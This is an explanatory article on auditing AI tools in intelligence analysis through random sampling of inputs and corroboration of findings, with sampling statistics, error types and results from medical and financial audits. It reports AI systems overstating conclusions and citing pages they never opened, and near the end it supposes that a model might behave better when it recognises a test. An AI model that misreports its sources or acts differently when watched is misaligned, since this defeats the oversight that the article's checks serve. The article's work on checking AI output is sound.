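# Checking AI in intelligence analysis by random spot-checks and independent corroboration

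## What are the two checks, and why were they proposed?

Intelligence agencies use AI to read, translate, sort and summarise more material than their staff can get through, and analysts cannot reproduce some of the results by hand. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonpartisan US group, with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggested two checks on such results. People can examine a random sample of the AI's input, or analysts can look for other sources that support its output.

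An input is an item that an agency gives the AI to process, such as a report, an intercepted message or an image. A finding is a claim or pattern that the AI passes to an analyst. In a spot-check, a person selects some inputs at random and compares each one with the AI's output. Corroboration is support for a finding from a source other than the one it came from. It is strongest when the other source is independent, meaning that its errors do not depend on those of the source being tested.

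Suppose an AI reads 20,000 foreign-language reports a day and passes 200 findings to analysts. If a linguist needed five minutes for each report, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, a full working day for more than 200 people. No agency would pay for that on top of the AI, so any human check has to be partial.

### What analysts do, and the rules for their work

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes the job of an intelligence service roughly as collecting and interpreting information that policymakers and military planners cannot get themselves. For example, a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's private deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles.

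All-source analysts combine and interpret reporting from human sources, intercepted signals, imagery and open sources such as newspapers. They spend much of the day on triage. A new item may support the analyst's current view, suggest that the view needs to change, or just look interesting. To tell which, the analyst has to weigh it against everything already known, including old reports that seemed unimportant when they arrived. When something matters enough to write up, the analyst settles on a central argument, chooses the evidence and writes a draft. Other offices then comment on the draft, and editors and managers review it. According to SCSP, the argument in a typical product rests on a few strong pieces of evidence. People collate that evidence by hand and can miss an item that adds nuance or contradicts the argument, which is one of SCSP's reasons for bringing in AI.

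In the United States, a 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence organisations, to put someone in charge of the quality of finished products. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the office established its standards in 2007, revised them in 2015 and approved them again in June 2023.

The standards themselves are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine more detailed rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. Several of the nine bear directly on AI output:

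- Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment, including the possibility that an adversary planted the information.
- Words for probability have fixed meanings. "Likely" stands for 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" for 95 to 99.
- Analysts must explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. This is separate from how probable the event is, and a product may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.
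- The text must keep the underlying intelligence apart from the analyst's own assumptions and judgments.
- Products should assess plausible alternative explanations, above all where the uncertainty is large.

Under ODNI's companion directive on citations, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), an analyst adds a numbered endnote each time a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find the original. The note should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. For example, an analyst who learned of a troop movement from a colleague's summary would normally cite the report behind the summary. A "source descriptor" sets out the strengths and weaknesses of a single source. The directive also strongly encourages a "source summary statement" about all the sources together, which should cover, among other things,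 which sources meaningfully corroborate each other and which conflict. Corroboration was thus part of analysts' work well before anyone suggested it for AI.

These rules also have some force after publication. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products from the past decade. An outside advisory board had found that they fell short of the tradecraft standards and of political independence.

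The two directives suit some AI findings better than others. If the AI translates one report, the analyst can cite that report, but if it finds a pattern across 20,000 reports, there is no single original to cite, and a note that a model found the pattern does little to help the reader judge it. ICD 206 defines a source broadly, as any originator or "discrete parcel of data or information" that contributes to the analysis, so AI output could arguably count as one. It also has a procedure for referring new kinds of source to ODNI for guidance. Some of the qualities it lists for describing a source, such as accuracy and possible bias, apply quite well to a model, though motivation is harder to apply.

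### How far AI has entered the work

SCSP and its Australian partner held their workshops in November 2023 and February 2024, when agencies were still wary of generative AI. Some managers had banned or severely limited it, and the tools in use mostly did narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

By June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery, was sending out products that no person had worked on. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, described the label on these products. It carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence, and a matrix showing which steps the machine performed, such as analysing the image or only disseminating the product. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to have this information so that they could ask further questions.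 The label helps with that, but nothing in his description suggests that it shows how often the machine misreads images. Whitworth said that a human may still need to double-check the machine's work for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

Whitworth's successor has since promised a blueprint for turning NGA into an "AI first organization", Breaking Defense reported in May (*AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

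CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in an April 2026 speech that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is not quite clear how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was written with no human involvement, while Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a longer account of the speech, says only that AI generated it. Neither outlet said what the report was about or how the agency checked the text.

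Ellis also announced AI "co-workers", which the CIA intends to build into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They will also help with triage and flag trends for human analysts to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

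Triage and trend-spotting matter most here because the AI's output in those tasks determines what an analyst sees. Whoever signs off on a draft can see a clumsy sentence in it, but a report that the AI has ranked as unimportant may never reach anyone.

Other officials have pressed for speed. Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach and that no such approach exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, wants AI to help its analysts go through very large stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects jobs that now take days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Checks that depend on human reading will have to fit into that pace.

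### The 2024 proposal

The report proposes the two checks as a fallback. It starts from the problem that users cannot see all the reasoning that leads to the output of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An analysis loses credibility with policymakers if they cannot understand how and why it used certain evidence. The report's preferred remedy is explainable AI, which means methods that describe how a system works overall or why it produced a particular output. With good explanations, analysts could keep meeting ICD 203 and ICD 206 much as before.

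SCSP sees a dilemma when full explanations are missing, because AI can identify patterns that no one can verify manually. An agency that acts on such a pattern may make a poor decision based on unverified analysis, while one that declines to deploy the AI may suffer an intelligence failure by missing a real pattern its analysts had no way to see.

An agency has options between trusting the AI and doing without it. It can treat an unverified pattern as a reason to investigate, for instance by pointing a satellite at the place in question, long before it treats the pattern as a reason to act. Satellites and linguists are scarce, though, and a stream of false leads would use them up. The report's suggestions also fall between trusting the AI and doing without it.

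The suggestions take up only a couple of sentences. Agencies may need to treat the AI as a source, much like a human informant, and assess it on its past performance and the context in which it operates. To do so, they may need "human spot-checking of randomly selected inputs", or a search for other sources that support the AI's output. The passage then calls for new frameworks and methods for evaluating AI systems as sources.

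The passage gives no sample size and no procedure for drawing or reading the sample. It also gives no test for deciding when the AI has done well enough, or when a second source really confirms a finding. It is best read as a sketch of where to look for assurance. An agency that wanted to follow it would have to work out almost everything else, beginning with what counts as an error.

### What each check examines

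Spot-checks give an agency some idea of how well the AI handles reports in general, while corroboration tests one particular claim.

In the invented example, suppose the agency draws 100 of the day's 20,000 reports at random and has linguists read them. Each report has a 1 in 200 chance of being in the sample, so if the 200 findings each came from a different report, the sample would on average contain just one of those reports. The agency would learn something about the AI's general reliability but almost nothing about the particular finding that an analyst wants to put in tomorrow's briefing. The analyst needs corroboration to check that finding. But even if analysts corroborated all 200 findings, they would learn nothing about the other 19,800 reports, from which the AI passed on no findings.

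The two checks also catch different mistakes. Suppose an informant wrongly reports that a cargo ship left port on Tuesday, and the AI passes this on as a finding. A spot-check of this report would find no fault, because the AI reproduced it accurately. Independent evidence, such as a satellite image from Wednesday that shows the ship still at the quay, would expose the error.

Now suppose the report was accurate, but the AI left out its last paragraph's mention of missile parts among the cargo. This is an omission, meaning that something important in an input is missing from the AI's output. Corroboration would not catch it, because nobody looks for corroboration of a claim they never received. Someone who reads the original report could notice it, which is why it matters that the 2024 proposal has people sample the inputs. A reviewer who looked only at the 200 findings could spot a bad translation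 or an invented detail by going back to the reports behind them, but would not see what the AI had passed over in the rest of the reports.

### Work that analysts could have done themselves

The usefulness of a spot-check also depends on the kind of work the AI has done. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), an essay on training by a researcher at the University of Lancashire, divides AI output into two categories. "AI-facilitated" outputs come from tasks that analysts could in principle have done themselves, given the time. "AI-generated" outputs, which analysts would probably not have reached alone, come from techniques that find previously unknown patterns in data.

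(The NGA's "machine-generated" label draws a different line. It records that no person took part in making a product. A count of aircraft on a runway could carry the label and still be AI-facilitated in Ellison's sense, since an analyst with the same image could count the aircraft too.)

Ellison thinks a fairly simple safeguard may often be enough for AI-facilitated work. Standing procedures would remind or require analysts to compare some of the automated outputs with a subset that people have produced manually, which is close to a spot-check. AI-generated work has no human version to compare with, because the analysis would be too difficult or too slow for most analysts to do. The models are also so complex that their outputs can be hard or sometimes impossible to interpret. Ellison therefore recommends more training, so that analysts can ask whether the tool suits the question, whether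 its training data resemble the case at hand, and what the output represents.

Ellison concedes that the distinction can be hard to make because the two kinds of output often occur together, and the AI in the example could easily produce both. It translates and summarises each report, which a linguist could do. Suppose it also detects a faint shift in wording across several months of reports and estimates that such shifts tend to come before troop movements. Linguists can check a sample of the translations, but they cannot check the inference in the same way, because the pattern could be a coincidence even if every translation they check is correct.

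The 2024 proposal responds to a dilemma about patterns that no one can verify manually, but spot-checks are most useful for work that people can verify manually. They can still show whether the material underlying a pattern is sound, which matters because a pattern found in bad translations is probably worthless. Corroboration is more useful for checking the pattern itself, since nobody has to repeat the AI's analysis. If the AI predicts that troops will move, imagery can show whether they did, though perhaps too late to serve as a warning.

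Either way, someone first has to decide that a finding needs checking. Ellison is particularly concerned about outputs that match what people already expected, because these get less scrutiny even though they may result from chance, a flawed method or deliberate deception. An analyst who has been predicting the troop movement for weeks is probably the least likely to ask for a second source.

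## How is a spot-check of AI inputs carried out?

SCSP's proposal doesn't include a procedure, but an agency could build a workable one from methods that researchers in medicine, finance and translation have used for similar checks. For the AI that reads 20,000 reports a day, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

### Listing the inputs and drawing the sample

The agency begins with a list of every report it sent to the AI that day. The list should come from the system that delivers the reports, because the AI's own records may leave out reports it could not read. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) examines a hospital tool that could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, of input and output together. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Current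 models can process far more text, but a corrupted file or a failed transfer could still keep a report from reaching them.

Next, the agency decides what counts as one item. In the example, the natural unit is a whole report, because the AI translates and summarises each report separately. If a finding draws on several reports, the checker needs all of them. The choice of unit also affects the headline figure, even when the material checked is the same. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which are tools that write up a doctor's consultation. They confirmed 618 flagged errors, but only roughly 265 were distinct, because several searches often turned up the same one. At least one error appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes.

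A computer then draws the sample with random numbers. It should do this after the AI has finished, so that nobody can give the sampled reports special treatment. No one should swap out a report because it is long or in a dialect that few linguists read, since the AI may well do worse on those reports. If no one can read a sampled report, the agency should record it as unchecked. The right sample size depends mostly on how rare the errors are.

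### Why the sample needs inputs as well as outputs

Tracing the AI's output back to the original exposes false statements but not omissions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain why for hospital records in *OmitEHR*. There is no fixed set of claims to verify, so a checker has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary covers them. The instructions for human annotators in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reflect the same asymmetry, since annotators mark additions only on the translation and omissions only on the source text.

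Reports that the AI wrongly discards are even harder to find from its output. RAND's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* describes systems that direct analysts to useful information and let them skip the rest. In the example, only a sample drawn from all 20,000 reports can include the ones that produced no finding.

The agency still needs a separate sample of findings, because a draw of 100 inputs would include hardly any of them. For example, it could draw 20 of the day's 200 findings and trace each one back to the reports behind it. The agency should keep the two sets of results separate, because a finding would have a 1 in 10 chance of selection and a report only 1 in 200. Simply pooling the results would give findings far too much weight in any estimate for the whole day.

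### Reading one report

Suppose the draw picks a report from a port city. In English, it reads:

> A clerk in the harbour office said the freighter would probably sail on Tuesday. The clerk's cousin, who works on the docks, saw soldiers load twelve crates onto it on Sunday night. The harbour has cancelled all leave for its pilots in the first week of March.

The AI produced this summary:

> A harbour clerk saw soldiers load twelve crates onto a freighter, which will sail for the northern islands on Tuesday.

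It also rated the report as routine shipping news and passed no finding to analysts.

The linguist first receives only the original and writes down what an analyst would want to know: the likely sailing date, the crates, the soldiers, who saw them, and the cancelled leave. The linguist then opens the AI's version. The check in *Trial Files*, on AI summaries of clinical trials, followed the same order. An annotator took seven facts, such as the sample size and the main outcome, from the published abstract of each of 30 randomly selected trials and then compared them with the summary. A fixed list makes the work quick, but it cannot catch an omission outside the seven fields. Intelligence reports vary too much for a complete list, but "who, where, when, and how does the source know?" would cover a good part of most of them.

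Reading the AI's version first would save the linguist time, but it would also suggest what the report is about, and the linguist could easily skip the pilots' leave if the summary already seemed complete. Fluent English is also little evidence that a translation is accurate. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), an expert review of AI translations of the ancient physician Galen, found that critical errors were common in passages with rare technical terms, even when the translation was otherwise adequate.

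The linguist then checks the AI's version for each item on their list, and finds no mention of the pilots. They also check the original for each statement in the AI's version, and find no mention there of the northern islands.

If another AI does the comparison, it may miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tried five kinds of remedy for this problem in AI judges of clinical notes, and none made the judges usable for checking single notes. Lin and colleagues had more success with a model trained on what clinicians had chosen to include in past summaries. An agency with a large archive of summaries by its own linguists could train a similar model, but it would still need people to test it.

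### Classifying the errors

The port report is short, but it can illustrate six kinds of error.

| Error | In the example | Can a checker find it from the AI's output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | The original gives no destination, and the AI supplied one | Yes, by looking for the destination in the original |
| Omission | The cancelled leave is missing | Only by reading the rest of the original |
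| Distortion | "Would probably sail" became "will sail" | Yes, by comparing the wording |
| Wrong attribution | The cousin saw the crates, but the AI credited the clerk | Yes, by tracing who said what |
| Wrong relevance judgment | The AI rated the report as routine | No, because analysts received no finding |
| False or forged input | The clerk invented the story, or someone planted the report | No, and the original looks just as convincing |

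Audits in other fields often use fewer categories. For example, *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* sorts failures into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. Intelligence analysis needs the longer list because so much depends on who said something and how they knew it. Corroboration is the main check for false or forged inputs, although an experienced linguist may notice odd phrasing in a forged report.

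Some real fabrications are blatant. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

Distortions are usually less obvious. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes calls in which a doctor said a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the AI recorded that the patient had received it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems on four sets of research questions, looking for conclusions stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. The study used AI models to gather the evidence and score the claims. On every set, each system materially overstated at least 22 percent of its conclusions. The figure was about 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to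 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. An analyst who must distinguish "likely" from "almost certain" would have to correct many of these.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes two ways attribution can fail. In one, an AI cited a British government page for its claim that an investigation of Amazon had closed in February 2024, but the page gave the date as 3 November. In the other, a claim about a $35 billion acquisition was true, but the page the AI cited had never existed. A checker who asked only whether the claim was true would have missed the second error.

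The checkers also need a written rule for inferences. In the study of physicians' calls, the AI inferred from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis that the patient had a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The reviewers labelled the diagnosis a hallucination because nobody on the call had mentioned it, though they did not report it as inaccurate. For intelligence work, a sensible rule would accept an inference if the AI labels it as one, and count it as a distortion if the AI presents it as part of the report.

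Such rules can greatly change the measured error rate. Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to decide which of 1,295 suspected errors to count. With the same model and evidence, the reviewers confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction to reject a suspected error wherever they defensibly could, and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. An agency that changes its rules between a spot-check in January and another in June therefore cannot tell from the two error rates whether the AI has improved.

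Finally, the linguist grades how serious each error is. A critical error is one serious enough to change a judgment or a decision. The missing sentence about pilots could be critical if it suggests that the port is preparing for naval traffic. The linguist may not recognize this, so an analyst who covers the country should help with the grading.

### Second readers and a threshold

Two careful readers will often disagree. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians label whether a summary covered each of 300 sentences from hospital records. Neither saw the other's labels or the AI's, and a third person settled the disagreements. The clinicians' agreement was 0.647, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it still left many disagreements to settle.

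In the example, a second linguist would read the port report in the same way, without seeing the first linguist's notes. If only one of them thinks the pilots' leave belongs in the summary, the country analyst can decide. The agency should keep both original verdicts, since frequent disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear. To save time, it could send the second linguist only the reports in which the first found an error, but this would not catch errors that the first linguist missed.

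Including some rejected errors in the second review also helps. Fox and colleagues gave a physician 21 confirmed errors mixed with nine that their AI reviewers had considered important but rejected, without saying which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 and judged all nine rejected errors to be real too, so the strict standard was leaving out real errors as well as false alarms.

Managers should write down how they will respond to the results before anyone sees them. For example, one critical omission might trigger a search for the same fault in similar reports. An error rate above a set limit in one language might mean that human translators take over that language until the problem is fixed. If managers choose the limit after seeing the results, they can always find a reason to accept the latest figure.

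### What the system must supply

None of this works unless the checker can get from the AI's output to the original and back. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, set out early requirements. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, considered what a generative AI tool would need for analysts to meet two of the nine tradecraft rules, the ones on separating intelligence from judgment and on weighing alternatives. Four of the requirements matter most for spot-checks:

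- The tool must cite source documents, so that analysts can view the originals and recreate the findings.
- It must show what it has taken directly from a document, for instance with quotation marks.
- It must be able to give the facts without characterising them, unless the user asks it to.
- When it does characterise them, it must keep this separate and give the background that led to it.

McMahon's example is a report from a surveillance team following an espionage suspect. The suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. The tool should list those actions. It may add that they could indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source that defines such behaviour, but it should not simply write that the suspect drove "evasively". A checker can compare the list with the team's report line by line, but to check "evasively" they would have to judge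 the driving themselves.

These requirements suit an analyst who starts from an answer and works back. Someone who starts from the inputs also needs a log of every report the AI received, including those it discarded, with the summary and relevance rating it gave each one. The log should also record the model version. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three AI scribes, so they could only date their results.

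AI research tools now commonly cite sources, but their citations are not always reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. An AI may also cite pages it never opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that one OpenAI model, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

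The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools record each step of an analysis in a searchable log, including the alternatives considered and the source biases weighed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a record of actions is not enough, because it often doesn't show which source supports which claim. The paper calls for linking every key claim to specific evidence and leaving contradictions visible. A spot-checker needs the log to find discarded reports, and the links to test a finding without rereading everything behind it.

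When the AI has counted or combined data from many reports, the checker should also be able to see the intermediate results. In an invented example from *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), someone asks how many different products customers returned. The AI answers five, the number of units returned, when the right answer is two. Its explanation looks plausible at a glance, but the intermediate table shows the mistake.

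### An audit of 198 segments

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, ran a check much like the one SCSP suggested, but on stock-market research. To measure how an AI-equipped data platform had changed financial analysts' reports, they split the reports into segments of under 2,000 characters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list the information sources, topics and analytical methods in each.

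To test the lists, the researchers drew 200 segments at random. They dropped two because the model had failed to respond. (An intelligence agency should count such cases as failures, since an analyst would have received nothing.) Two undergraduates familiar with this kind of report then compared the model's output with the original for each of the remaining 198. They judged whether the output was fully accurate, described any fault, and counted the incorrect and missing items. Where their counts differed, the researchers used the higher one.

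| | Sources | Topics | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items the model listed | 784 | 670 | 126 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 48 | 6 |
| Missing | 12 | 24 | 5 |
| Incorrect or missing, as a share of items listed | 2.81% | 10.75% | 8.73% |

The results look worse by segment, because a single faulty item was enough to fail a segment. Both students passed 145 segments, or 73.23 percent, as fully correct. This rate did not differ significantly between reports from 2023 and 2024, or between reports that used the platform and those that did not. This mattered because the researchers were comparing those groups.

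The design has two strengths. The students worked from randomly chosen originals, so they could notice what the model had left out, and they counted missing items separately from incorrect ones.

The two students rarely faulted the same segments, however. One found fault with 41 segments and the other with 16. Since 53 segments failed in total, both students can have faulted only four of them, and chance would have produced about three. Some disagreements were matters of taste, such as whether "COVID impact" is a topic about the company or about the wider economy. No third reader settled the disagreements. Xue and colleagues treat the combined figures as a lower bound on the model's accuracy, but with so little overlap, a third student might well have found more faults.

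The students also had the model's output in front of them as they read, which may have made missing items harder to notice. They checked short passages but not the later step that merged the lists for a whole report, and they did not grade how serious the errors were. Xue and colleagues conclude that accuracy was relatively high overall, but they do not say what error rate would have been too high. GPT-4o-mini is also well behind current models, so an agency could learn more from the study's design than from its percentages.

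### How often AI leaves things out

Incorrect items outnumbered missing ones in that audit, 64 to 41. Medical audits have mostly found the opposite. Physicians who commented on 147 AI summaries for Kahl and colleagues mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. They gave free-text feedback rather than checking every line. The tool also ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, so the ratio may not hold for newer systems. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), reviewers compared GPT-4 summaries of 100 randomly selected emergency visits with the doctors' notes. They found omissions in 47 percent of the summaries and hallucinations in 42 percent, a much smaller gap.

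Lin and colleagues tested summaries of 25 hospital stays written by a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their tool suggested possible omissions, and two clinicians reviewed up to ten for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians judged only what the tool had suggested.

Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1 percent of all errors in their audit, compared with 54 to 86 percent in the earlier audits they considered. Much of that gap may come from different counting methods. One earlier study measured the share of notes with an omission and found 18 percent, close to the 15.4 percent that Fox and colleagues found using the same measure.

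## How much can a random sample show?

If an AI omits something from 15 percent of its summaries, even a random sample of 20 will very probably contain an example. But an intelligence agency also has to worry about critical errors that affect perhaps one report in several thousand, and a sample large enough to reveal the common errors can easily contain none of the rare ones.

### The chance of catching an error

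Let p be the share of the day's reports in which the AI made an error, and suppose for now that a linguist who checks one of them always notices. A report drawn at random is free of error with probability 1 − p. If the agency draws n reports, the chance that every one is free of error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one error is whatever remains:

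1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 report in 100 has an error, a random sample of 100 reports has only a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one report with an error.

The sample size that gives a 95 percent chance comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners the same formula in *Sampling Methodologies* (2020). The times below assume five minutes per report, as before.

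| Reports with an error | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one | Linguists' time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The last sample is larger than the whole day's intake of 20,000 because the simple formula assumes an endless supply of reports. In fact, a linguist who has read 10,000 of the day's reports has only 10,000 left that could contain an error. An exact version of the formula accounts for this shrinking supply. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies it to shipments as small as 100 salamanders. If 2 of the 20,000 reports contain an error, the exact version gives a sample of about 15,500, so the linguists would still have to read more than three quarters of them. For samples of a few hundred, the two versions give almost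 the same answer.

The number of reports in the sample therefore matters far more than the percentage. Factories once commonly inspected a fixed share of each batch, and the textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows how badly this works. Suppose 4 percent of the items are defective, and an inspector checks a tenth of each batch and rejects the batch if any checked item is defective. A batch of 50 passes 81 percent of the time, while a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2 percent of the time. An agency that checked 1 percent of everything would make the same mistake, because it would check 50 reports a day in a language with 5,000 daily reports but only two in a language with 200.

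Suppose 4 of the day's 20,000 reports contain a critical error and the agency checks 300. Each report has a 1.5 percent chance of selection, so the chance of missing all four is about 0.985⁴, or 94 percent, and the check catches at least one on about 6 percent of such days.

Over 30 days, the chance of at least one catch rises to 1 − 0.9413³⁰, or about 84 percent. But by then the AI has made 120 critical errors, and the samples have contained fewer than two of them on average, while the rest have passed through unchecked. One catch may lead the agency to search older reports for the same fault and find some of the others, but often too late to help whoever relied on them.

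### A sample with no errors

Suppose the linguists check 300 reports and find nothing wrong. The same formula, turned around, gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result. Set (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 again and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well for samples of more than about 30. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

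If a random sample of 300 reports contains no misreadings, the upper limit on the AI's error rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 20,000 reports a day, the agency therefore cannot rule out about 200 misreadings a day. The true number may well be much lower, or even zero. But if it were 200 or more, a clean sample of 300 would occur on at most one day in 20.

*Statistical Quality Control* calls it an "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. The OCC likewise tells examiners that they cannot rule out exceptions unless they test every item.

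A small sample can miss many more errors. If the agency traces 20 of the day's 200 findings back to their sources and all 20 are sound, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be wrong at the same level of confidence. To vouch for its findings, the agency would have to check far more than 20 a day or combine results from many days.

If the linguists find errors, the limit rises. One error in 300 reports moves it from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and two move it to about 2.1 percent. The observed rate with two errors is only 0.7 percent, and a manager who reported that figure alone would leave out most of the uncertainty. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners find two faulty loans among 29, an observed rate of 7 percent, but they have to report that up to 20 percent of the loans could be faulty.

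Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but it assumes that the researchers would have noticed any side effect that occurred.

### Errors that the checkers miss

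Linguists miss some of the errors in the reports they check. If they notice a share s of the errors, called the checker sensitivity, then checking a randomly drawn report reveals an error with probability s × p instead of p, and the chance of catching at least one error in n reports becomes 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ.

Veterinary inspectors use a formula of this kind. For foot-and-mouth disease, *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* combines the chance that an animal that looks sick has the disease with the chance that the laboratory test then detects it. It uses the result, the chance of detection for each sampled animal, to calculate the number of samples.

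For a clean sample, the corrected limit is the original limit divided by the sensitivity. If linguists notice 60 percent of errors, the 1 percent limit rises to about 1.7 percent, or some 330 reports a day. To get back to 1 percent, they would have to check 498 reports rather than 299. The monthly chance of catching one of the four daily critical errors falls from 84 percent to 66 percent.

The agency can measure the sensitivity by planting known errors in the checking queue, but that measurement is uncertain too. If linguists catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 46 to 72 percent. At the low end, the limit for a clean sample of 300 is about 2.2 percent. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, so the real limit could be higher.

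False alarms pull the other way. Specificity is the share of good reports that a checker correctly passes. A standard correction from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses both quantities:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the linguists flag 9 of 300 reports, or 3 percent. If they catch 60 percent of the faulty reports and never flag a good one, the best estimate of the true error rate is 5 percent. If they wrongly flag 1 good report in 100, the estimate falls to 3.4 percent. If they wrongly flag 3 in 100, false alarms alone could account for all nine. A few false alarms distort the estimate more when real errors are rare, so it's worth having a second reader confirm each flagged error.

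The correction also matters if an agency uses another AI as the checker. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an AI judge marks every answer as correct, and so reports perfect accuracy however bad the answers are. The paper recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on answers that people have also graded, then using those estimates to correct the score.

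*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which an automated judge caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. As a rough illustration, the paper estimates that if such a judge reports a defect rate of 10 percent, the true rate is between 29 and 56 percent. If the judge reports zero, nobody can put any limit on the true rate without separate data from people. If the agency had itself measured a sensitivity of 20 percent, a clean sample of 300 would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 5 percent, or 1,000 reports a day.

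### Estimating, detecting and deterring

People take samples for different reasons, and the same 300 reports may serve one purpose well and another badly.

One purpose of a random sample is to estimate the error rate. If 12 of the 300 reports contain an error, the estimate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2.3 to 6.9 percent. This is precise enough for managers to judge whether the AI is roughly as reliable as a human translator. To halve the width of the range, they would need to check about four times as many reports.

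Another purpose of sampling is to detect rare failures, where catching even one is very valuable. The four critical errors a day are failures of this kind, and 300 reports are far too few to find them promptly.

Sampling can also deter misconduct. The best-known example is probably the inspection of civilian nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official objective of these inspections, which is the timely detection of diverted nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The IAEA has added that deterrence is relevant in very few real cases, if any. Deterrence can work even when inspectors check only a small share of the material, if the penalty is severe enough and a potential cheater knows about it.

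Estimation and detection both apply to a model, but deterrence mostly doesn't. The chance that a linguist will check a translation does not make a translation model more accurate. Retraining the model on the results may improve it, but this is correction rather than deterrence. A model might conceivably behave better when it recognises a test, which is another reason to draw the sample only after the AI has finished.

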